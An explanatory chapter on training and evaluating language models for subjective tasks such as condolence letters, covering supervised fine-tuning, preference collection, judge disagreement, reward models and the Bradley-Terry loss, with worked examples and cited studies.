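# Training and evaluating language models on tasks with no single correct answer

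## Tasks without one correct answer, and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that replies to text with text, producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People use these models for arithmetic and programming, where an answer is right or wrong. They also use them for stories, speeches, advice and private letters, where several answers can be good and competent judges disagree about which is best. A request for a story or a letter is a *subjective task*, because people have to rank the answers by judgement and no answer key, test or proof can do it for them.

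There is no sharp boundary between tasks with one correct answer and tasks without one. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts "When was Netflix founded?" at the objective end of a range and "What should I name my child?" at the subjective end, with other requests anywhere in between. Subjective requests are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort about 37,000 real chatbot requests, and the model classed 26,070 as allowing many valid answers and 8,817 as allowing only one. The sample included only short, one-message requests in English, so the three-to-one ratio may not hold for everything people ask.

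### A letter of condolence

Suppose somebody sends a model this request: "My colleague Anna's father, Martin, died last week after a long illness. She often talked about his Sunday phone calls. Please write her a short letter from me, and tell her I'll cover her work." The model could reasonably answer with a brief letter:

> Dear Anna, I was so sorry to hear that your father died. Please leave your work to me for as long as you need.

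It could also write a warm one:

> Dear Anna, I have thought of you every day since I heard about Martin. You often told me about his Sunday calls, and I could always hear how much they meant to you. I hope the people who love you are close by this week, and that in time those calls will be a happy memory. He is at peace now, and you are both in my prayers. I'll look after your work, so you don't need to worry about it.

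Or a frank one:

> Dear Anna, I don't know what to say about your father's death, and I doubt anything I could say would help much. He was ill for a long time, and that must have been awful to watch. Some people feel relief as well as grief afterwards. If you do, there is nothing wrong with that. I'll cover your work until you're back.

Any of these letters would be acceptable to send. Published advice helps rule out bad letters, but it doesn't establish which of these is best. *Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families* (Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and Azoulay, 2016) summarises what medical journals recommend to doctors who write to a dead patient's family: keep the letter short, write it by hand, acknowledge the death and the pain, mention the patient, offer further contact and add a personal touch. The brief letter does best on length, the warm letter on the personal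 touch, and the frank letter on acknowledging the pain.

### Why no single letter is best

Sometimes many answers are about equally good. The warm letter could open with the Sunday calls instead of the news, and Anna would presumably be just as glad of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, and a reader can study them for quite a while without preferring either. In such cases, a model should learn a range of answers. When a judge has to name a winner, the choice means very little.

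The warm letter's last lines raise a different problem because people hold different values. Some mourners want to hear about peace and prayer, while others find it hurtful. Calderwood and Alberton (2022), in *Consoling the Bereaved*, interviewed 20 parents in Ontario whose child had died, and the remarks that parents quoted as unhelpful included "Your loved one is at peace now". They also cite an earlier study in which 312 college students imagined a grandparent's death and felt that some religious phrases improved a message, or at least did it no harm. The findings don't flatly contradict each other, since losing a child differs from losing a grandparent. Still, a devout reader and an atheist could want opposite things from the same letter, and better prose would not satisfy both. People also differ over candour. Calderwood and Alberton found neither "death" nor "died" in any of the 170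 sympathy cards they examined, whereas doctors are advised to acknowledge the death.

Judges can also share their values, agree about every feature of two letters, and still rank them differently without anyone making a mistake, because they weigh the dimensions of quality differently. Suppose two experienced editors both give the warm letter 9 out of 10 for warmth and 4 for brevity, and the brief letter 5 for warmth and 9 for brevity. The editor who counts warmth double prefers the warm letter by 22 points to 19, while the editor who counts brevity double prefers the brief letter by 23 to 17.

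Experts who share a profession and write to much the same readers can still disagree about how to do a task. Hayward, Makinde and Vasudev (2016), in *Letters of condolence*, surveyed 47 consultants in cancer and palliative care in Yorkshire. Thirty-six would not use a fixed template. One thought a standard letter worse than no letter, while another liked the efficiency, provided there was room to adapt the wording. Some wrote as soon as they heard of the death, and others preferred to wait until after the funeral. They weighed the personal touch against reliability and their own time, and reached different balances. For this sort of reason, *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats each of nine experts as a separate target for a model to match, rather than averaging them.

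Judges also disagree for other reasons. One may assume that Anna goes to church and another that she doesn't, in which case a line of background would settle it. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, distinguish such ambiguous inputs, where missing context allows several readings, from inputs whose meaning is clear but about which people still differ. Judges also make mistakes, such as marking a letter down because they misread the request. Developers should remove errors and keep real differences of view, as *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends. Carelessness seems to explain the smaller share of disagreement, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trace most of the disagreement in two collections of judgements to vague requests and personal taste.

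*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that vote counts don't reveal why judges split. If half the judges pick the warm letter and half the frank one, the tally is the same whether they chose more or less at random, hold firm and opposite preferences, or saw no difference and ticked a box because the form required it.

### Tasks that a program can check

A program can easily check a model's answer to an arithmetic problem. If the model has to multiply 17 by 24, one line of code can compare its answer with 408. Code is nearly as easy to check. If the task is to write a function that puts names in alphabetical order, a program can test the function on lists whose correct order is already known. Neither check depends on anyone's taste. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives this as the reason why training with *verifiable rewards*, which come from an automatic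 check of correctness, has concentrated on mathematics and code.

A task can have many right answers and still be testable. Thousands of different functions sort names correctly, and the test accepts all of them. The condolence letter is harder because it has no test that accepts good letters and rejects bad ones. A program can confirm that the letter has fewer than 150 words, contains the name Martin and offers to cover Anna's work, but a dreadful letter could pass all three checks. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes the real objective in creative writing and summarising as a hidden quality that no checker measures. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that answers to open-ended requests can also succeed in part. A letter may be kind but too long, or tactful but vague, and a plain pass or fail doesn't record this.

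Checkable tasks also have a subjective side. Two functions may both pass every test even though one is very hard to read, and a developer may want to reward clear style or a shorter answer as well as correctness. But a check still determines most of the evaluation for these tasks, while evaluating the letter depends almost entirely on judgement.

### What each stage of training adds

The first stage of training produces a *base model*, a program that only continues text. The developer trains it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some notes on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the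 dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Given the request about Anna, a base model may write a letter, but it may equally well continue with a second request about somebody else's bereavement, since web pages often contain lists of such requests.

*Post-training* is all the training that comes after the base model, and it aims to make the model behave as its developer wants. Researchers often call the model in training the *policy*, meaning the model viewed as a set of probabilities over possible answers to a prompt, which is the text the user sends. For Anna's letter, an early policy might produce something like the warm letter 50 times in 100, the brief letter 20 times, the frank letter 5 times, and something useless the other 25. Post-training changes these probabilities, and its main methods differ in what they need from people.

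*Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, trains a model on example answers. Somebody writes a good letter to Anna, and the developer trains the model to give high probability to that letter, token by token. The prompt and its answer together make an *exemplar*. From enough exemplars, the model learns the basic behavior of an assistant, such as replying to the request, laying the reply out as a letter, and stopping at the end. An exemplar shows one answer in detail but gives no information about any other, so the model doesn't learn whether the frank letter would have been just as good, or what a tactless one looks like.

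*Preference learning* trains a model on choices between answers. A judge reads two letters, usually written by the model itself or a closely related one, and picks the better one. Lambert notes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, and plenty of people who would struggle to write to Anna could say in a minute which of two letters they would rather receive. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the generation-verification gap and bases its training method on it. A choice also shows the model what to avoid, because one letter in each pair is rejected. But it contains much less detail than an exemplar, because it records only which letter the judge preferred. The judge may have picked the warm letter for its length, its mention of the Sunday calls or its piety.

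In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes a batch of answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the key difference from SFT is that the model learns from its own outputs instead of text written by an expert. This lets it find a good letter that isn't among the exemplars. People rarely score each letter by hand, because a training run produces too many. Instead, they supply something a program can use to compute the score.

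The feedback can come from judges' choices between answers. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which letter the judges would pick, and uses its predictions as scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is both preference learning and reinforcement learning. Other preference methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. The feedback can instead come from a *rubric*, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines as a structured set of standards for judging a response. A rubric for Anna's letter might include "names Martin", "offers practical help" and "does not tell her how to feel", each with a weight, and another language model would mark the letter against it. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and choices between answers are the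 two dominant sources of feedback for post-training where no automatic check exists.

A developer can usually use several of these methods in turn. The best-known early example is InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first collected written answers, then collected rankings, and finally ran reinforcement learning with a reward model.

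### The number that has to rise

All of these methods change the model's internal settings a little at a time, in the direction that improves some number. For the multiplication, that number can be the share of correct answers, which can be checked with arithmetic. For the letter, any number a developer could use stands in for somebody's judgement. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same difficulty, that many real tasks have no single, unambiguous truth against which to define a reliable reward.

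In SFT, the number is the probability that the model gives to the exemplars. If the people who wrote them all favoured warm letters, training will make brief letters rarer, even though no one judged the brief letter to be worse. In preference learning, suppose six out of ten judges pick the warm letter over the frank one. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the model learns that warm is better than frank, and the other four judges' preference is lost. With a rubric, somebody decided that naming Martin deserves more weight than keeping the letter short. When a language model does the marking, the result still depends on the judgement of the people who trained that model and wrote its instructions.

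Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general. Lambert adds that a reward model at best reduces many dimensions of quality to one number. Training on that number can work well if the judges are careful and resemble the people who will use the model. But training responds only to the number, so if the judges favour long letters, longer letters will score higher, whether or not Anna would want to read them.

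Instead of relying on judges, a developer could measure how a letter affects the person who receives it. Doctors have tried something similar. Kentish-Barnes and colleagues designed a trial across 22 intensive-care units in which some bereaved relatives would receive a condolence letter 15 days after the death and others would not, with a telephone questionnaire on anxiety and depression at one month. The evidence from trials of condolence letters is mixed. *Implementation and Delivery of a Comprehensive Bereavement Program in Pediatric Palliative Oncology* cites one study in which a letter that also offered a consultation reduced symptoms of grief, and an intensive-care trial in which a letter alone did not reduce them and may have made them worse. Even if the results were clear, someone would still have to decide whether a condolence letter should be judged by how much it lowers a questionnaire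 score.

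## Fine-tuning on answers written by people

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers written by people. Before training a model to write good letters, a developer has to choose the requests, find people who can answer them well, and check their work. On subjective tasks, these steps determine much of what the model will learn about taste, because the training only teaches it to imitate the answers.

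### Choosing prompts

Prompts should cover the range of users' requests. The simplest way to get them is to have the writers make them up, as Meta did for its Llama 2 chat models. Its report, *Llama 2* (2023), includes a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements and the poem the same writer supplied. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took three quarters of its prompts from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, where good answers already existed.

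A model can also write the prompts. *ALMA* (2024) describes a method that starts with 5,000 prompts and repeatedly has a base model write a new one after seeing three to five examples, until there are 100 million. A random sample of these would contain mostly common requests and might miss a rare one such as Anna's letter. The method therefore sorts the prompts into a million clusters of similar requests, picks perhaps 50,000 clusters for a round of training, and takes one prompt from each. *ALMA* uses the prompts for training on feedback, but the same sorting would help a developer choose which prompts to pay people to answer.

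For literature, it is often easier to start with the answer and generate the prompt, because good stories are plentiful but rarely come with prompts. A developer can give a model a passage from a published story, have it describe what happens, and use the description as the prompt and the passage as the answer. Researchers call this *instruction back-translation*.

Some evidence suggests that varied training questions improve a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange, which covers subjects from physics to cooking, and another on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose titles are all "how to" questions. A language model graded both copies' answers for helpfulness, and the Stack Exchange copy did clearly better. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways too, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

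### Recruiting writers and checking their answers

Meta put its applicants through four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions, mostly on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria 80% of the time. In the third, they graded and ranked answers in another 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff marked the answers by hand.

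Tests like these exclude careless writers, but on a subjective task they also exclude careful ones whose taste differs from the developer's. If Meta's team had preferred warm letters to frank ones, an applicant who preferred frank letters would have scored lower and would not have been selected to write them.

The guidelines writers follow narrow the range of answers further. Meta told its writers to avoid criminal, dangerous, abusive and sexually explicit content. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of their answers themselves and tried to keep a consistent tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. They did this because their early experiments suggested that a consistent format improved the model.

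At Meta, content managers reviewed the finished answers and approved those that followed the instructions, fitted the earlier conversation, contained no language errors and broke none of the content rules. They could fix small faults themselves, and they sent answers with large ones back with comments. These criteria help reviewers find defects, but not tell a letter that would comfort Anna from one that is merely correct, so whether the letter is comforting still depends on the writer.

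Automatic filters take less work, but they suit only the kind of text they were designed for. Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person. A model trained on the filtered answers scored about half a point higher on the six-point scale than one trained on unfiltered answers. But the same filter would discard all three letters to Anna.

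### The SFT loss

Training then makes the exemplars' answers more probable. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with its current internal settings $\theta$. The *SFT loss* for one exemplar is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position in the human-written answer, the model receives the prompt and the preceding tokens of the answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token the writer used. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum of these losses.

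Take a very short condolence message, "So sorry". It has three tokens: "So", "sorry" and a marker that ends the answer. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The end marker gets the lowest because few letters stop after two words. The loss is

$$-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.25 = 0.693 + 0.223 + 1.386 = 2.303$$

The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, and $-\ln 0.1$ is also 2.303, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. More than half of the loss comes from the end marker, and training pushes hardest to raise that marker's probability. If a few training steps raise the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.27 and the loss drops to 1.309.

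The training loss is summed over only the answer's tokens. Meta's engineers set the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero so that the model learned to write replies rather than requests. They trained on the full set of examples twice.

Loss, whether on the exemplars or on other people's answers, is an unreliable guide to how well a model writes. Zhou and colleagues tracked their model's *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss per token) on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers held out of training. Perplexity rose as training went on, which engineers usually take as a sign that a model is memorising its exemplars, yet the model's own answers were getting better. A plausible reason is that a good answer can use quite different words from the one in the test set, and the loss penalises every different word. The researchers chose the final version by reading its answers to 50 spare prompts.

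### When two writers disagree

Now suppose that two people answer the request about Anna, and one writes the warm letter while the other writes the frank one. Both letters start with "Dear Anna, I". The next word is "have" in the warm letter and "don't" in the frank one, so the model has to split its probability between them. If it gives $p$ to "have" and $1-p$ to "don't", the average loss at this position is

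$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ this comes to 0.693. At $p = 0.9$ it comes to 1.204, because the loss falls slightly on the warm letter and rises much more on the frank one. The minimum is at 0.5, so the model learns to write each letter half the time. It doesn't learn a compromise between them, because the words after "have" continue the warm letter and the words after "don't" continue the frank one.

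The same holds for other proportions. If a share $q$ of the writers send the warm letter, the average loss is $-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $p = q$. With three warm letters for every frank one, the model should write a warm letter three times in four. This is exact only for a model that fits its exemplars perfectly. In practice, each writer answers different prompts, and the model has to predict the style from the wording of a new request.

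When both letters are good, this result is sensible and gives users some variety. But the formula has no term for quality, so a clumsy letter counts as much as a good one. If one writer in twenty is tactless, the model learns to be tactless about one time in twenty. *Llama 2* notes that even proficient writers vary a great deal, and that the model learns the whole range, including the worst answers. With SFT alone, the developer's main remedy is to find those answers and remove them before training.

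### How much a few exemplars can do

If every bad exemplar does harm, a small set chosen carefully might work better than a large one that wasn't. Zhou and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2023. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) on 1,000 exemplars, without preference learning or reinforcement learning. They took 400 exemplars from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories from a given premise, and 50 from a research collection, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

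They then asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than the one from GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, in 43% of cases, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA matched or beat DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had been through RLHF, in 65% of cases. It also beat a model of the same size that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-generated examples.

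Adding a few training examples sometimes had a large effect. The first version of LIMA was trained on no conversations longer than one exchange, and it failed to meet the request in 15 of 42 conversational turns. After the team added 30 example conversations and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46. In a separate test, the model could produce text with a complex structure only when six examples were included in its training data.

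The researchers explain this with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities when the base model is trained. Fine-tuning, on this view, mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, the number of examples should matter little. In their tests, the grades stayed flat when they increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold.

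Later work supports part of this. Two months afterwards, *Llama 2* reported that results improved notably when Meta set aside millions of exemplars from outside collections and used fewer, better ones. Meta also found that 1,000 exemplars about dates were enough to teach the model to keep track of what had happened by a given year. But Meta's smaller collection still contained 27,540 exemplars, far more than LIMA's 1,000. By 2026, laboratories were also using fine-tuning to teach long tasks such as programming with tools, and the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 greatly expanded their exemplars for that purpose.

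A few good examples can give a model the manner of an assistant, but making it write well every time is harder. The LIMA paper reports that, of 50 answers from its model marked by hand, half were excellent and 12% were failures. It adds that an unlucky sample can produce a weak reply, and that writing such examples took a great deal of mental effort and would be hard to do on a larger scale.

### Why laboratories moved from writing to choosing

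Many members of Meta's team at first preferred written answers to comparisons, because a written answer carries more information than a choice between two answers. They changed course after comparing the quality of 180 human-written answers with that of answers from the model they had just fine-tuned. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the writers'. Paying people for text that the model could already match made little sense, so the team stopped at 27,540 written answers and put more effort into comparisons, eventually collecting more than 1.4 million.

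*Llama 2* gives further reasons to train on comparisons. People seem to be more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write their own, and comparisons teach the model to stop producing its worst answers, which remain after SFT. A model trained by SFT imitates its writers, so it should do no better than the best of them. Comparisons avoid this limit because judges can recognise better answers than they could write.

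This argument is persuasive, but the check behind it was small. Meta's own staff made the comparisons, and *Llama 2* doesn't report how often the model won. Meta also didn't measure the ceiling, but only argued that there should be one. And a ceiling set by the best writer is only a problem if that writer isn't very good. Meta had hired people who could pass a test of grammar and style, and it is fair to ask what would happen with exemplars from much better writers.

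### Fine-tuning on a novelist's books

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 famous authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers were paid $75 per passage. For each one, they received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the passage's content. They had no time limit.

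The researchers produced the AI passages in two ways. For *prompting*, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and excerpts that the human writers received, without training the models further. For *fine-tuning*, they bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and used instruction back-translation to turn each passage into a training example. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work, excluding the original passages that the human writers had to emulate.

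Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers were the expert judges, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers did the same task online. For *quality*, both groups chose the better-written passage. For *style*, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its style. They made 10,920 judgements in all.

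| Readers and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: AI chosen | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | about 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | about 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | about 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. The ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. When experts choose the AI passage 74% of the time, those odds are 74/26 and 26/74, so the ratio is about 8. This is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes the preference look stronger than it is. The table's percentages for prompting were calculated from the odds ratios using this relation.

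Experts clearly preferred human writing to prompted AI writing, and fine-tuning reversed their preference. The reversal was large for style and much smaller for quality, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%. General readers already leaned towards the AI on quality before fine-tuning, but they hardly agreed with one another about particular passages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08 with prompting and 0.12 with fine-tuning, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts.

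Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that experts dislike. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those the detector rated as more AI-like, and clichés explained about a sixth of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it. Training each model on a single author may also have helped, by giving it one consistent style to imitate. The amount of text by an author made no visible difference to the results.

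The experiment has limits. It used short passages, and writing a good page is easier than writing a good novel. The human writers were imitating someone else, which most of them would not choose to do, and they worked from 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author had published. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage. Fine-tuning was also not the only difference between the two procedures, since prompting used three models and 50 authors, while fine-tuning used one model and 30 authors. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show what SFT could do for a base model.

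Some of the same researchers have followed up the work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, and the AI passage in 62% after it was fine-tuned. This appears to be the same experiment with fewer general readers, so it shouldn't count as a replication. The paper also gives the judges' reasons. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and the choice of images. In interviews, many of the writers said they had lost confidence in their own taste after learning that they had picked the AI passage. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning on novels can make models reproduce long stretches of books they had memorised earlier. Chakrabarty and colleagues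 had checked their passages for copying and found little overlap with the originals.

The 2025 experiment compared AI imitations of writers such as Junot Díaz with students' imitations, not with the writers' own work. Popular accounts can make the finding sound stronger than it is. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, which introduces an interview with the novelist Vauhini Vara, describes students who preferred the AI imitations to the writers' own work or couldn't tell them apart.

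Even with these limits, the experiment weakens the case against fine-tuning on written exemplars. Meta had concluded that its writers had little left to teach the model. In this experiment, the exemplars were much better written, and ordinary SFT on them improved a model's writing from clearly worse than that of trained writers to slightly better, as judged by trained writers. The median cost was $81 per author.

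### Human answers as anchors of style

When judges compare two letters, a model has usually written both, so training can only favour one kind of model-written prose over another. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports that optimisation relying purely on model-generated text tended to drift towards a recognisable machine style, which was often verbose and formulaic and lacked the nuance of skilled human writing.

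The GLM-5 team responded by bringing back human answers late in training. After SFT and two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model went through a further round for general tasks, including writing and role-play. In this round, the team added answers by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors", so that the model would pick up more natural patterns. This effect is plausible, because human prose removed much the same kind of machine style in the experiment with novelists.

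It is hard to tell how well the method worked. *GLM-5* introduces it in a single paragraph, without saying how many human answers the team used, who the experts were or how the answers entered the training. "Anchor" could mean several things. The team might have added the SFT loss on the human answers to the reinforcement learning objective, which would teach the model the wording of those answers. Or it might have shown the answers to a reward model as a standard for scoring, in which case the model being trained would never have imitated them directly.

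The paragraph also gives no measurement of the original drift, such as how much longer or more repetitive the answers had become, and no comparison with a version trained without the human answers. The team tested GLM-5 against its predecessor on translation, multilingual conversation, instruction following, general knowledge and tool use, and GLM-5 did better on all of them. But the two models differ in many other ways, so these gains don't show how much the experts' writing helped. To find out, the team would have to run that round of training with and without the human answers and have skilled readers compare the results blind.

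## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

To fit a reward model, a developer needs thousands of comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers and a judge's choice between them. How the developer collects the comparisons affects what the reward model learns.

### Where comparisons come from

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, from the chip company NVIDIA, is one of the larger public collections of comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took real messages to chatbots and had two different models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Judges then compared the answers, producing 40,476 comparisons. Using two models makes the answers more likely to differ in ways a judge can see. However, a reward model trained on these comparisons learns only about the kinds of answers those 17 models wrote, and the model a developer later trains may write quite differently.

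Developers can also use existing comparisons instead of paying for new ones. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million existing judgements of 2.8 million texts. For fiction, these include Reddit votes, magazine editors' selections and book deals. They reflect what readers and editors reward outside a study. But votes also depend on things other than the text, such as the time of day a story was posted, so the researchers had to look for these influences and correct for them.

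### Choosing, rating and ties

A judge could score each letter instead of choosing one. But a score such as 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning, as *UniCreative* (2026) points out, and one judge's 8 may be another's 6. According to Lambert, developers usually train on relative choices and keep ratings as extra information.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 and then say which of two answers they preferred. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the judges still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which would not have been visible from the ratings alone.

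Language models also seem to judge better when they see both answers. *MENLO* (2025) had them judge how natural answers sounded in 47 languages, and showing them two answers side by side raised their accuracy at picking the preferred one by up to 18 points. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that a side-by-side view can exaggerate small differences in tone or style. It can also produce circular preferences, in which a warm letter beats a brief one, the brief one beats a frank one, and the frank one beats the warm one.

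For the HelpSteer2 data, NVIDIA asked judges to say whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither was valid. It gave them no option to declare a tie, so that they would choose a side and look harder for differences. When the team averaged several judges' choices, 22% of the averages still rounded to zero, meaning a tie, and the team left those pairs out of training.

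The strength of a preference is useful to record, but it partly reflects the judges' habits. In the HelpSteer3 data, one contractor's judges mostly gave firm verdicts, while another's, who handled the non-English prompts, mostly hedged. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their judges differently, though easier prompts could also explain the difference.

The order of the answers can matter too. HelpSteer2's judges preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Perhaps they remembered the second answer better, or the stronger model's answer came second more often. A developer can deal with the memory effect by randomizing the order.

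### Crowd workers and experts

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries judged the HelpSteer3 answers. NVIDIA required them to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. Its requirements were less strict for general prompts, which would presumably include Anna's letter.

It is fairly clear what a science expert knows that a crowd worker doesn't, but an expert on condolence letters could be an editor, a palliative-care doctor or somebody who has recently lost a parent, and they might choose differently. In the experiment with novelists' styles, trained writers strongly preferred human passages to those from prompted AI, while general readers slightly favoured the AI passages for quality. A reward model fitted to one group's choices would have steered a model away from what the other group liked.

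Developers often check the judges by measuring how much they agree. HelpSteer2's judges started at 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team then kept the three closest judgements for each pair, dropped pairs on which those three were still far apart, and dropped pairs whose judgements averaged to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, partly because the filtering removed disagreements by design. Wang and colleagues used similar filters for HelpSteer3 because a large disagreement suggests an "overly subjective" task or a judge who missed something. This is sensible for code, but with letters it can discard real differences in taste.

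### What a choice can and can't convey

Choosing the better of two finished letters is easier than writing a good one, because a writer has to find a good letter among all the possible ones and can go wrong in any sentence.

A judge can prefer one text to another without knowing why. Spangher and colleagues measured how much of people's preferences can be put into words. They had language models propose criteria that might explain the judgements, then predicted the judgements from those criteria and from checks a program could run. They compared the results with the predictions of a model trained directly on the texts and judgements. The criteria recovered at least 85% of the preferences that could be predicted in code, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. A gap remained even after the researchers allowed for the estimated value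 of criteria they had failed to find. This suggests that training on choices can teach a model some things about good writing that a list of criteria would miss, though the researchers don't claim to have shown that the gap consists of unspoken knowledge.

But a choice alone doesn't record the judge's reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of comforting a friend who has lost his job. One message says that everything happens for a reason and tells him not to stress too much. A human judge objected that this brushed his pain aside. A reward model comparing the same two messages instead produced the criticism that the other one's opening, "I'm so sorry to hear", might sound too sombre. NVIDIA asked its judges to explain each choice in a sentence or two, which makes such differences visible.

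### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each answer a score $r$, and assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice:

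$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores the warm letter 1.2 and the brief letter 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the warm letter is 0.69. If the judge does prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$, and training widens the gap a little. If the judge prefers the brief letter, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient more than twice as large.

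Suppose that ten judges compare the two letters and six choose the warm one. Over all ten choices, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the developer keeps all ten choices, the gap therefore reflects how divided the judges were. If the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so that comparison sets no limit on the gap.

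Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the choices equally well. A score of 1.2 doesn't mean that the warm letter is good, because two terrible letters could have the same scores as two excellent ones.

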